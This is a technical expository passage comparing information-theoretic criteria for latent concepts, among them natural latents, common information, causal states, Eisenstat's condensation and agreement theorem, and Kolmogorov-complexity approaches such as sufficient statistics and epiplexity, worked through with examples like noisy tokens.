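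For all three observables together, K is 0 because no bit appears in all of them, but Wyner's measure is 3 bits because a mediator must contain U, V and T. A latent made of these three bits wastes nothing under the cost identity, but it isn't one concept in any useful sense because the bits are unrelated.

### The price of exact mediation

For most pairs of observables, C is greater than the mutual information, and the difference limits how close a mediator can come to being natural. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an equation for the redundancy errors in their looser, stochastic form. For any latent and any two observables,

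I(L;X2|X1) + I(L;X1|X2) = I(L;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|L)

If L is an exact mediator, the last term is zero and I(L;X1,X2) is at least C. The two redundancy errors therefore add up to at least C − I(X1;X2), which is 0.34 bits for the noisy tokens. The symmetric topic's errors add up to exactly this minimum, so no other exact mediator is closer to being natural by this measure.

The same bound applies to continuous measurements. For two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.9, K is 0, the mutual information is 1.20 bits and Wyner's measure is 2.12 bits, so the redundancy errors of an exact mediator add up to at least 0.93 bits. For a correlation of ρ, this minimum is log₂(1 + ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the minimum approaches 1 bit, or half a bit per measurement, the same as for the exact bias of Carol's coin. If the measurements are identical, the minimum is zero, because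 either measurement is then a natural latent.

Leaving a little dependence unexplained reduces the redundancy errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the best compromise has a mediation error and two redundancy errors of about 0.18 bits each. As the correlation approaches 1, each error rises to about 0.21 bits.

### The shortest mediator is not the topic

The symmetric topic carries the least information about the noisy tokens, but another mediator has less entropy. This latent has two states. In the first, which has probability 4/9, both tokens show animals. In the second, which has probability 5/9, each token independently shows animals with probability 0.1 and tools with probability 0.9. We can check that it reproduces the data:

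- Both tokens show animals with probability 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.01 = 0.45.
- Both tokens show tools with probability 5/9 × 0.81 = 0.45.
- Each of the two possible disagreements has probability 5/9 × 0.09 = 0.05.

This latent has an entropy of 0.991 bits, slightly less than the topic's 1 bit, so the shortest mediator is not the topic that generated the tokens. It is also not unique, because swapping animals and tools gives another mediator with the same entropy.

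Kumar and colleagues solved this minimization for every pair of binary observables, and their formula gives these two latents, so 0.991 bits is the minimum for a single pair. Their proof shows that no two states of the shortest mediator can allow the same set of values for a token. If two states did, we could always lower the entropy by choosing one of them to make more extreme and adjusting their probabilities to keep the predictions the same. The symmetric topic isn't the shortest mediator because a token can show animals or tools under either topic.

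The table compares four mediators for the noisy tokens, all of which make the same predictions.

| Mediator | Entropy, H(L) | Information about the tokens, I(L;X1,X2) | Total bits when the tokens are sent separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first token | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.469 |
| Two topics; both tokens wrong 5.3% of the time | 1.000 | 0.873 | 1.596 |
| Two states with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 1.512 |
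| Three topics, one of them "no clear subject" | 1.522 | 1.069 | 1.922 |

A different latent has the lowest value in each column. The asymmetric latent has the least entropy, the symmetric topic carries the least information about the tokens, and the copy gives the shortest total description. So "the simplest latent that makes the tokens independent" is ambiguous unless we say which of these quantities measures simplicity.

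The asymmetric latent saves only 0.009 bits here, but the saving grows as the tokens become less reliable. If they disagree 45% of the time, the shortest mediator has an entropy of 0.44 bits, while the symmetric topic still has 1 bit. The choice between the mirror images is also unstable. If animals make up 51% of tokens and the disagreement rate stays at 10%, the shortest mediator has a state in which both tokens are certain to show tools. At 49%, it instead has a state in which both are certain to show animals. Somebody who estimates the frequencies from a sample could easily get either mediator.

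Encoding many pairs together lowers the common entropy per pair. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which two yes-or-no observables are never both "no" and the other three combinations are equally likely. One pair needs a mediator with 0.918 bits of entropy, so separate mediators for two independent pairs need 1.837 bits in total. A joint mediator for both pairs needs at most 1.753 bits.

For the noisy tokens, the entropy per pair falls toward 0.890 bits as the block gets longer. This limit, the exact common information rate, is higher than Wyner's 0.873 bits because Wyner's measure allows small errors in the probabilities, as long as they vanish for long blocks. Kumar and colleagues had left open whether the two measures are always equal, and *On Exact and ∞-Rényi Common Informations* (Yu and Tan, 2018) used this kind of pair to prove that they aren't. A mediator that approaches 0.890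 bits per pair can't consist of an independent latent for each pair, since each latent would need at least 0.991 bits. It has to encode unrelated texts jointly, which makes it a poor candidate for a concept that describes any one of them.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of how much memory a random process requires, applies mediation to two observables, the process's entire past and its entire future, which must be independent given the model's state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The entropy of the causal states is the process's statistical complexity.

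Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic. They predict the future as well as the whole past does, and they are a function of any other summary of the past that predicts equally well. If we treat the first noiseless token as the past and the second as the future, cat and dog belong to the same causal state because the second token has the same distribution after either one. The causal state is therefore the 1-bit topic, not a 2-bit copy of the token.

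Merging doesn't help with noisy tokens. Suppose a long text consists of animal and tool tokens, and each token differs from the previous one 10% of the time. Any two neighboring tokens then have the same four probabilities as the noisy pair. Only the last token matters for predicting the next, and its two values give different predictions. The causal state is therefore a copy of the last token, and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. Copying one token makes sense here because it has already appeared and the other hasn't, though the choice seemed arbitrary when the two tokens had equal status.

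Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, ask whether it takes less memory to generate a process than to predict it. A generator only has to produce symbols with the right probabilities, so its state doesn't have to be a function of past symbols. They found the generator with the least entropy for every two-symbol process in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. For the stream of noisy tokens, this generator has the same two states as the asymmetric mediator, with probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, and needs 0.991 bits.

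The difference is largest when the tokens are almost independent. If neighboring tokens differ 45% of the time, prediction still takes 1 bit, but generation takes only 0.44. Wolfgang Löhr had already used a three-state generator to show that the two tasks can take different numbers of bits. When neighboring tokens differ 10% of the time, its states match the model with three topics, one of which is "no clear subject". Löhr's generator needs less than 1 bit when neighboring tokens differ between 38.6% and 50% of the time, but Ruebeck and colleagues show that it is never the smallest.

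A reader who sees only the tokens can't use the generator's smaller state. After an animal token, the generator is in its first state with probability 8/9, and after a tool token it is always in its second. So even a reader who knows the entire past has, on average, 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the state. The reader can track the probability of each state, but these probabilities have one set of values after an animal token and another after a tool token, so storing them takes 1 bit, the same as the causal state.

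*Divergent Predictive States* (2021) describes causal states as minimal only among models in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Smaller generators are hard to find. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) reports that there is no systematic way to calculate how much memory the smallest generator needs, and that researchers know the amount only for selected cases.

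Ruebeck and colleagues point out that, in model selection, a penalty on the entropy of the states should never select the causal states over a smaller generator, although a penalty on the number of states might. Both models of the noisy stream have two states, so a penalty on the number of states can't distinguish them. A penalty on entropy selects the generator, whose states a reader can't determine from the text so far.

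## Can one score in bits recover the independence structure?

Each measure so far gives a latent one score for the data as a whole, and under most of them a copy of the first token scores at least as well as the topic. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) instead requires the code to be short for every question someone might ask about part of the data, as well as for the whole.

Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks look up answers in notebooks, and each notebook has tags listing the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has a matching tag. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and lower is better. Suppose the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics each contain an explanation of differential equations. The clerk has to carry the same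 explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving it to a separate notebook with both tags reduces the total. Putting everything in one huge notebook would also avoid the repetition, but then the clerk would have to carry all of it to a visitor who asked only about fluid mechanics.

### Latents with tags

In the mathematical version, observables X₁, ..., Xₙ replace the questions and latents replace the notebooks. Each nonempty set A of observables has one latent, L_A, which contributes only to the observables in A. Three observables therefore have seven latents: L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the single observables, L₁₂, L₁₃ and L₂₃ for the pairs, and L₁₂₃ for all three. Many latents can be constants, which are like empty notebooks. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine its value.

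Somebody who asks about a set B of observables needs every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The simple score adds up the entropies of these latents:

simple score of B = Σ H(L_A), over all A that overlap B

The conditioned score counts only the uncertainty about each latent that remains once the broader latents are known:

conditioned score of B = Σ H(L_A | every L_C with C larger than A and containing it), over all A that overlap B

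If A overlaps B, every larger set that contains A also overlaps B, so the reader always has the broader latents. The two scores differ when, for example, L₁₂₃ is the topic of the three noiseless tokens and L₁ is the whole first token. The simple score for the first token is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, because it counts the topic twice. The conditioned score is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The latents for a question determine the answer, so neither score can be less than the joint entropy of the observables in the question. A condensation is perfect if its conditioned score equals this entropy for every question, and simply perfect if its simple score does.

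### Five ways to store a text

The table gives the conditioned scores, in bits, for five ways to store the three noiseless tokens.

| What the tokens share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each token is stored whole | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The topic, shared by all three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The topic, shared by tokens 2 and 3 only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
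| A copy of token 1, shared by all three | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The whole text, shared by all three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Joint entropy (the minimum)* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement reaches the minimum in every column. If each token is stored whole, answering any question about two or more tokens means counting the topic's bits more than once. The third arrangement has the right concept but puts it in the wrong place, so the first token has to include its own copy of the topic. Answering a question that combines the first token with another therefore takes an extra bit.

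The last column is the total description length from the previous section, where the topic, the copy of the first token and the whole text all tie at 4 bits. The shorter questions break the tie, because someone who asks only about the second token doesn't need the exact first word, but has to read it if the shared latent is a copy of the first token.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. Suppose the data are 36 points in the plane, in four clusters that form two groups of nearby clusters. A model could generate the points one by one, with each depending on all the earlier ones. Its score is perfect for all 36 points together but very poor for the last point alone, because that point depends on the other 35. A model that generates the whole set from one random vector has a similar problem. A better model has a latent for the center of each cluster, which contributes only to that cluster's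 points, and one for the center of each group, which contributes to the points of two clusters. Its score is close to the minimum for most questions, because a single point already locates its cluster fairly accurately.

### What a perfect score requires

Consider first an arrangement with one shared latent L, which contributes to every observable, and a private latent for each observable that contains its full value. The conditioned score for a set B is H(L) + Σ H(Xi|L), where the sum covers the observables in B. This is the code length from the previous section, restricted to part of the data, so the same identity gives

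conditioned score of B = H(X_B) + H(L|X_B) + TC(X_B|L)

where X_B stands for the observables in B together. The last two terms are waste.

A question about one observable Xi involves no total correlation, so its waste is H(L|Xi), which is L's redundancy error. A perfect score on every such question requires L to be redundant. The waste for a question about all the observables includes TC(X|L), so a perfect score on that question requires L to be a mediator. An arrangement of this kind is therefore perfect exactly when L is a natural latent.

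With many latents, the waste still splits into two parts that can't be negative. One is the uncertainty about the latents in use that remains after seeing the observables in the question. The other measures how far these latents depart from a particular Bayesian network, in which the parents of each latent are all the latents that contribute to a larger set containing its own. Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect if and only if both of these statements hold:

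- Every observable determines each latent that contributes to it.
- The latents satisfy the independences of this Bayesian network.

So one score in bits per question is enough to guarantee a whole pattern of conditional independence, and only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible questions need to be checked. Perfect scores on the single observables imply the first condition, and a perfect score on all of them together implies the second. All the other scores must then be perfect too. If the scores are imperfect, the waste on any question is at most the waste on the full set plus the waste on each of the question's observables asked about separately.

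Condensation also works for the three observables (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U), for which the smallest mediator lumps three unrelated fair bits together. A condensation can keep the bits as separate concepts by storing V in L₁₂, T in L₂₃ and U in L₁₃. A question about one observable then takes 2 bits to answer, and a question about two or three takes 3 bits. These equal the joint entropies, so the condensation is perfect.

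### When two people condense the same data

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat's agreement theorem states that each of Alice's latents is then a function of Bob's latents for the same set of observables and all sets that contain it. The same holds with Alice and Bob exchanged.

The theorem follows from repeated use of the fact that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose that Alice has a latent T that contributes to three observables:

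1. X1 determines T, and Bob's latents for X1 determine X1, so they also determine T. Bob's latents for X2 determine T for the same reason.
2. Bob's latents for X1 are independent of Bob's latents for X2, given the latents that contribute to both. These common latents are therefore a mediator between the two groups, and T is redundant between the groups, so the common latents determine T.
3. The same argument with X3 leaves only those of Bob's latents that contribute to all three observables.

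The theorem has to include the latents for larger sets, because Alice and Bob can divide the same information differently between levels. In the topic example, Alice's L₁ might record only which of the topic's two words the first token is, while Bob's L₁ records the whole token. Alice's L₁ then determines Bob's only when combined with the topic.

Suppose the scores are imperfect, but the waste on every question is at most ε bits for each person. Adding up the errors from each step of the proof shows that Bob's corresponding latents leave at most (2k − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about a latent of Alice's that contributes to k observables. This bound is 5ε for the topic of three tokens and 1,999ε for the topic of a 1,000-token text.

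Eisenstat's general theorem avoids most of this growth by using groups of observables where the proof above uses single ones. Suppose Bob has one latent for the whole text, one for each half, and one for each token. Alice can infer the topic from either half. Bob's latents for the two halves have only the whole-text latent in common, so the proof needs only one step and adds only three errors. The redundancy errors are also smaller, because Alice can infer a topic far more reliably from 500 tokens than from one. The theorem can also compare Alice's latent with a slightly larger collection of Bob's, in case Bob has stored some of the information under a neighboring set of observables.

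In *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) suggests that an approximate uniqueness theorem of this kind could explain why people can learn language from each other, and why different neural networks learn representations that partly correspond to one another and to human concepts. The theorem shows that such agreement is possible in principle, but it explains these cases only if people and networks come close enough to satisfying its assumptions.

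One assumption is that Alice and Bob start from the same observables. *Condensation* reports that Eisenstat calls these "given variables", partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. A follow-up essay, *Condensation and relevance*, adds that Alice and Bob need only agree that the variables exist, not necessarily on their values. This is still a lot to agree on, because dividing two noiseless tokens into topic bits and choice bits removed their natural latent, and it also removes the shared topic from Bob's perfect condensation.

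### From natural latents to condensations and back

Any natural latent over all the observables gives a condensation. Suppose L has a mediation error TC(X|L) of at most ε, and each observable leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about L. We can make L the latent that contributes to everything and store each observable whole in its private latent. The conditioned score for any question X_B then exceeds the minimum by H(L|X_B) + TC(X_B|L). Each term is at most ε, so the excess is at most 2ε.

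In the other direction, a condensation gives a latent for every group B of two or more observables, namely the bundle of all latents that contribute to at least two members of B. If every conditioned score is within ε of the minimum, the bundle has a mediation error of at most ε over B, but it satisfies only a weak form of redundancy. If any one member of B is left out, the rest still determine the bundle to within ε bits, but a single member may not be enough. In the example with three fair bits, the bundle for all three observables is (U, V, T). Any two observables determine it, but one observable contains only two of its bits.

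To get an ordinary natural latent over B, we keep only the latents that contribute to every observable in B. Each observable determines these latents to within ε bits. Whether they also mediate depends on how much else smaller groups of the observables share. If the latents we keep leave at most δ bits of uncertainty about the full bundle, their mediation error is at most ε + kδ, where k is the number of observables in B. For the three noiseless tokens, the topic is the only shared latent, so δ is zero. For the three pairs of bits, no latent contributes to all three observables, so δ is 3 bits and the bound is useless.

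A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each over a different group of observables. In the clustered-points example, each cluster's center is roughly a natural latent over that cluster's points. Condensation also accounts for what remains after the shared concepts are removed, which the theory of natural latents leaves out.

The agreement theorem for condensations implies Wentworth and Lorell's result that any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other. If Alice and Bob each put their natural latent at the top of a condensation, there is no larger set of observables where other information could be stored, so each top latent is a function of the other alone.

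### Noisy tokens again

With two observables, the only shared latent is L₁₂, so a perfect condensation exists exactly when a natural latent does. The two noisy tokens have no natural latent, so they have no perfect condensation. Adding a third noisy token doesn't change this, because a single noisy token never determines its topic.

The best arrangement depends on how often people ask each question, unless there is a perfect condensation, which needs no more bits than any other arrangement for any question. For example, with two noisy tokens, storing each separately is best if people only ask about one at a time. If they always ask about both, storing a shared copy of the first token wastes nothing. The table shows the total waste if every possible question is asked once.

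| Shared latent | Two noisy tokens | Three noisy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None; each token is stored separately | 0.53 bits | 2.75 bits |
| A copy of the first token | 0.47 bits | 1.50 bits |
| The topic | 0.72 bits | 1.32 bits |

The topic is the worst of these choices when the text has two tokens and the best when it has three. The waste from the topic is the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing the tokens in the question, which is 0.30 bits for one token, 0.13 for two and 0.05 for three. The waste from storing tokens separately grows by more than half a bit with each additional token in the question. The copy wastes nothing when the question includes only the first token, or that token and one other, but such questions make up a smaller share of the total as the text gets longer.

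Condensation therefore favors the topic over a copy only when there are enough questions about several tokens. This result is weaker than the exact theory's, and it depends on a choice of weights that the data don't determine.

### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring a low score on every question rules out many sensible latents that can be inferred only from several observables. Eisenstat has therefore proposed a looser condition, called almost perfect condensation, with three requirements. Only a limited number of latents can be non-constant. Each latent, along with any broader ones above it, must be inferable from any sufficiently large sample of the observables it contributes to. The latents must also approximately satisfy the independences that hold in a perfect condensation.

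Eisenstat's example uses a bag of dice, each with its own unknown bias. Each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observables. One sum gives little information about either die's bias, but many sums that involve the same die are enough to estimate its bias accurately. If the pairings are varied enough that no two dice contribute to nearly the same observables, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

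If the latents in each condensation contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables, we can match Alice's latents one to one with Bob's, so that each approximately determines its partner. Otherwise, we can guarantee only that each of Alice's latents is determined by a small number of Bob's.

A random walk shows why we can't always expect one-to-one agreement between latents. Suppose a walker moves one step forward or back at random at each moment, and the observables are the walker's positions over time. Alice divides the walk near the middle and uses the position there as a latent, then divides each half in the same way, and so on. Given the position at any moment, the walk before that moment is independent of the walk after it, so the independences hold exactly wherever Alice cuts. Bob can cut at different moments with equal justification. His latents need not match any of Alice's,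 but a few of his positions from nearby times give a good deal of information about each of hers.

Eisenstat acknowledges that these conditions have no clear relation to compression, although the original theory was built on code lengths. In the dice example, somebody who asks about a single sum has to read the biases of two dice, and describing those biases precisely can take far more bits than describing the sum. The conditioned score for that question is therefore very poor, even though the condensation is almost perfect.

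Later work partly connects the two. If every conditioned score is within ε of the minimum, the inference and independence conditions hold with errors of at most ε, though the limit on the number of latents has to be assumed separately. The reverse requires a stronger inference condition, that the observables in a question are enough to infer every latent needed to answer it. If the errors are at most ε and the question uses m latents, its waste is at most (2m − 1)ε. Questions about one sum of dice or one noisy token fail the stronger condition. Low scores are therefore sufficient but not necessary for the independence structure, and an agent could have well-organized concepts while scoring badly on short questions.

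### Two coins and whether they match

Some data have no perfect condensation for a different reason. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips, and X3 is their XOR, which records whether they differ. This is essentially the example on which greedy search failed. Each observable has an entropy of 1 bit, and any two or all three have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

We can work out how much each latent would have to add to the conditioned scores in a perfect condensation:

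1. A question about all three observables uses all seven latents, so their costs must add up to 2 bits.
2. A question about X1 and X2 uses every latent except L₃. It also has to cost 2 bits, so L₃ costs nothing. The same argument applies to L₁ and L₂.
3. A question about X3 alone leaves out L₁, L₂ and L₁₂, and has to cost 1 bit. Since L₁ and L₂ cost nothing, L₁₂ must cost 1 bit. By the same argument, so must L₁₃ and L₂₃.
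4. The three pair latents already cost 3 bits, but the total is 2 bits, so L₁₂₃ would have to cost −1 bit.

Entropy can't be negative, so no perfect condensation exists. The −1 is the interaction information of the three variables, I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|X3) = 0 − 1. *Condensation* gives negative interaction information as the basic reason why perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. By the same arithmetic, the waste on the three single questions and the full question must add up to at least 1 bit, so the waste on at least one of the four is a quarter of a bit or more. If we replace the coins with random 100-bit strings, that lower bound rises to 25 bits.

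There is no natural latent either. A redundant latent would have to be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone. Since X1 and X2 are independent, it could only be a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the total correlation at 1 bit.

The best imperfect condensations use different concepts. We can store each observable separately, which wastes 1 bit on the question about all three and nothing on any other. We can also treat the two coins as the concepts, storing X1 in L₁₃ and X2 in L₂₃ and computing X3 from them. This wastes 1 bit on the question about X3 alone and nothing on any other. If every question counts equally, both arrangements have the smallest possible total waste, but one has no shared latents and the other has two. By symmetry, any two of the three observables could serve as the coins. An observer who knew how the data were produced would choose X1 and X2, but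 the probabilities would be the same if any other two were the coins and the third were computed from them.

Nonnegative description lengths don't guarantee a perfect condensation. For the two noisy tokens, the same arithmetic gives 0.47 bits for each private latent and 0.53 bits for the shared one. In a perfect condensation, each token would have to determine a shared latent with 0.53 bits of entropy, but the only latent that both tokens determine is a constant, which has zero entropy.

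### Are these the right costs?

The results depend heavily on two assumptions about the information desk: visitors ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds both hard to justify except by the theorems they make possible. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as a single, more complex question. The clerk could use instructions in a master notebook, instead of fixed tags, to decide which other notebooks to fetch.

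If we drop these assumptions and still count only the text fetched, the theory becomes trivial. We could minimize that text by writing a separate, compressed answer to every possible question, including every combination of questions, and fetching only the answer we need. The answers would share nothing, so there would be no reason to form general concepts. Demski suggests that a penalty for storage could restore the incentive to share. If only storage counted, it would be best to compress everything together, as in ordinary description length minimization. Useful abstractions might lie between that extreme and fully separate answers, but nobody has yet shown that a theory of this trade-off would have an agreement theorem like Eisenstat's.

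Condensation also ignores how much computation it takes to use a latent. The clerks can spend unlimited time following the notebooks' instructions, so a latent that makes the answer very hard to work out can score as well as one that contains it explicitly. Finding good latents is a separate problem, and Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for minimizing the scores it defines. The number of sets to consider doubles with each additional observable, reaching about 10¹⁵ for 50 tokens. People have limited time to form concepts and reason with them, so a low score is at best part of what makes a concept useful to them.

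Another objection concerns fractions of a bit. A coin that almost always lands heads has far less than 1 bit of entropy per flip, but recording one flip takes at least one symbol, 0 or 1. This affects the version of condensation for actual strings, but not the scores above, which use entropy. A latent that records the coin's bias can't shorten the record of a single flip, so it appears to have no benefit. *Condensation and relevance* considers treating several flips as one observable, which makes compression possible again, but calls this an "unfortunate blemish" because it combines things the theory is supposed to keep separate.

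The essay illustrates an alternative with a weather record. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the strings 0, 10 and 11 give each day its own code with no waste. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, the same strings average 1.67 bits per day, although the entropy is only 1.58 bits. Ordinary compression recovers the difference by encoding many days together, but then nobody can look up one day without decoding others. Demski proposes an alphabet whose symbols can count as different numbers of bits, each equal to −log₂ of the symbol's probability. Three equally probable weather symbols would then count as 1.58 bits each, and every day could keep a separate entry. Demski is unsure how best to build a full theory of condensation on such an alphabet. The alphabet also doesn't guarantee a readable code, because a sender who cares only about total length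 can still mix the days together.

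## Do the criteria still agree for a single string of data?

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so every criterion considered so far depends on how likely each possible text is. Someone with a single text or genome has no distribution to start from. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in the data itself. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

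The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Two strings are algorithmically independent if their algorithmic mutual information is close to zero, and conditionally independent given a third string z if it is close to zero when every program also receives z. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) explain in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* that if a long series of pairs comes from one distribution, the algorithmic mutual information per pair approaches the ordinary mutual information on average. After 10,000 pairs of noisy tokens, the string of first tokens and the string of second tokens would share about 5,300 bits. The two measures can also differ. Suppose two people each write down the first 1,000 binary digits of π. Their strings match completely but share very little algorithmic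 information, because a short program prints them both.

No program can compute K(x) for every string x, but searching for short programs gives upper bounds. Most theorems about K hold only up to a constant or a term logarithmic in the string's length. The one-bit topic of a single short text can't be distinguished from that error, so the examples below use long strings.

### Splitting a string into structure and noise

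Algorithmic statistics applies the two-part code to one string. The model is a finite set A that contains x, and the description names the set and then the position of x within it:

K(x) ≤ K(A) + log₂ |A|

where |A| is the number of strings in A. If the two sides are nearly equal, A is a sufficient statistic for x, and the simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), it divides the information in x into relevant structure, expressed by the set, and remaining randomness, expressed by the position.

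For example, a 1,000-bit string x might contain 700 ones and have no other pattern. The set of all 1,000-bit strings with 700 ones has about 2⁸⁷⁶ members. Specifying the number of ones takes about 10 bits and specifying x's position in the set takes about 876, for a total of about 886 bits. The set that contains only x is also a sufficient statistic, but it isn't minimal, because its description includes all the noise.

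Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, describe the tempting idea of using the minimal sufficient statistic to remove noise caused by dust and scratches from an old music recording. This would work if the statistic contained the music and the second part of the code contained the noise.

The noiseless topic example shows one difficulty. A typical collection of 1,000 texts with three tokens each has a complexity of about 4,000 bits. We could use any of these sets as a model:

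| Set of possible collections | Bits for the set | Bits for the position |
|---|---|---|
| All collections of this kind | almost 0 | 4,000 |
| Those with the same list of topics | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Those with the same choice between the topic's two words for each first token | 1,000 | 3,000 |

All three are sufficient, so the total length doesn't favor the topics over the word choices. The first is the minimal one, and it treats the topics as noise.

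### Models that describe the halting problem

A minimal sufficient statistic can also be large, but its content is then stranger. Vereshchagin and Shen construct a model that works for any string. They run every program of up to m bits in parallel and list the strings printed, in order of appearance. The finished list contains Ω_m strings, and they cut it into blocks whose sizes are the powers of two in the binary expansion of Ω_m. Naming a block of 2^j strings takes about m − j bits, and locating x within it takes another j bits. If m equals K(x), the total is as short as possible, so the block containing x is a sufficient statistic. Its members may have nothing in common except that they appeared at around the same time.

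For every model of x, one of these blocks is no more complex, gives a total at least as short, and is easy to compute from that model, all up to logarithmic terms. A block that takes i bits to describe has the same information as Ω_i, the number of strings with complexity at most i. Anyone who knows Ω_i can solve a version of the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. They can run all programs of at most i bits until Ω_i different strings have appeared. By then, every program a little shorter than i bits that will ever stop has stopped.

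Now suppose that x has a minimal sufficient statistic of i bits and that any simpler model gives a much longer total description. Every minimal model then contains the same information, Ω_i. Observers would agree on this information, as we want, but it depends only on i. Two unrelated recordings with minimal models of the same complexity would yield the same "structure", and it would have nothing to do with music. Vereshchagin and Shen comment that "this looks like a failure".

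A good description of data need not be about halting programs. A string of length n either has a good model of about i bits or shares about i bits of information with Ω_n. The probability that a short randomized program prints a string without a good model of i bits is at most 2^(−i) times a polynomial factor in n. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* reports a remark by Leonid Levin that suggests such strings are unlikely to occur in nature. For data from a simple random process, then, the minimal model is almost always tiny and leaves out the topics, or the music. For the rare strings that need a large model, that model is about halting, so minimality alone does not recover the concept in either case.

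### Restricting the models

One response is to allow only certain sets as models. If noise flips individual bits, a natural family is the Hamming balls, each containing every string that differs from some center in at most r places. Finding a simple ball that contains the data is then the same as finding a simple string close to it. The set of all noisy recordings isn't a ball, so a short description may have to put the music in the center. However, Vereshchagin and Shen describe strings that have an excellent model in general but only poor ones among the Hamming balls, with a loss proportional to the string's length. Restricting the models also requires deciding in advance what noise looks like, and the result depends largely on that decision.

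Another response is to require a short program that computes the model from the data and also halts on every other input. Such models are called strong. They correspond to simple ways of sorting all strings into classes, much like latents that are functions of the observables. The list of topics gives a strong model, since a short program can sort any collection of texts by topic. A block may not be strong, because the obvious program for finding a string's block would never halt if the string were missing from the list the blocks come from. Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem by Alexey Milovanov that some strings have a strong model that no strong block comes close to matching in complexity and size. If a minimal sufficient statistic is strong, a short program that always halts can also compute it from any other sufficient statistic.

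For some strings, no strong model is as good as the best ordinary model. Strength also doesn't determine which concept to use in the topic example, because a short program can just as easily sort texts by the word choices in their first tokens.

Limiting computation excludes the blocks in a different way, because finishing the list takes longer than any practical time limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider programs P that assign probabilities to data within a time limit T, and minimize

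length of P + E[−log₂ p_P(D)]

where D is the data and E is an average over its possible values. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. The first measures structure that an observer with limited computation can learn, and the second measures what looks random to that observer. The average means that the definition again requires a distribution.

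A limit on computing time can make structured data look random. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer who can't find the seed in time has to treat the string as random. A time limit can also give an observer more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, and an observer with unlimited time could simulate the grid exactly. An observer with limited time does better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as patterns that move across the grid, and its best program can be longer than the one that generated the data.

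Epiplexity therefore makes concepts depend on the observer's resources, which seems right for people and neural networks. But it measures only how much structure the best program contains and doesn't divide that program into latents. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) uses a conditional version, the length of the best program for encoding one data object given another. Existing estimates are poorly suited to being optimized during training, so the paper proposes an approximation that a neural network can optimize as it trains.

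### Independence without probabilities

Janzing and Schölkopf start from several strings, such as texts or genomes, and ask which influenced which. Their algorithmic Markov condition is a Bayesian network's independence assumption with strings in place of variables. Once we have the shortest description of a string's parents, the other strings that it doesn't influence provide no further help in describing it. They prove that this holds exactly when

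K(x1, ..., xn) = Σ K(xj | shortest description of xj's parents)

up to a constant. The independences of a graph therefore hold if and only if describing each string from its parents is as short as the best joint description. If one latent string is the parent of all the others, the right-hand side is the single-string version of the code that sends the latent first.

The theorem doesn't determine which graph to use. A graph in which every string has arrows from all the earlier ones always satisfies the equation, because we can describe strings one after another without waste. A copy of the first string also qualifies as a latent, just as a copy of the first token did. We still need a preference for graphs with fewer arrows or for smaller latents.

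Janzing and Schölkopf justify the condition by assuming that a short program computes each string from its parents and an input of its own, and that these inputs are independent. The graph must include every relevant common cause. If the same complicated rule generates two strings, the rule counts as a link between them. Background knowledge also affects what counts as a link. The genomes of two strangers share a great deal of information because both people are human, so a geneticist looking for relatives should measure what the genomes share beyond a description of the human genome.

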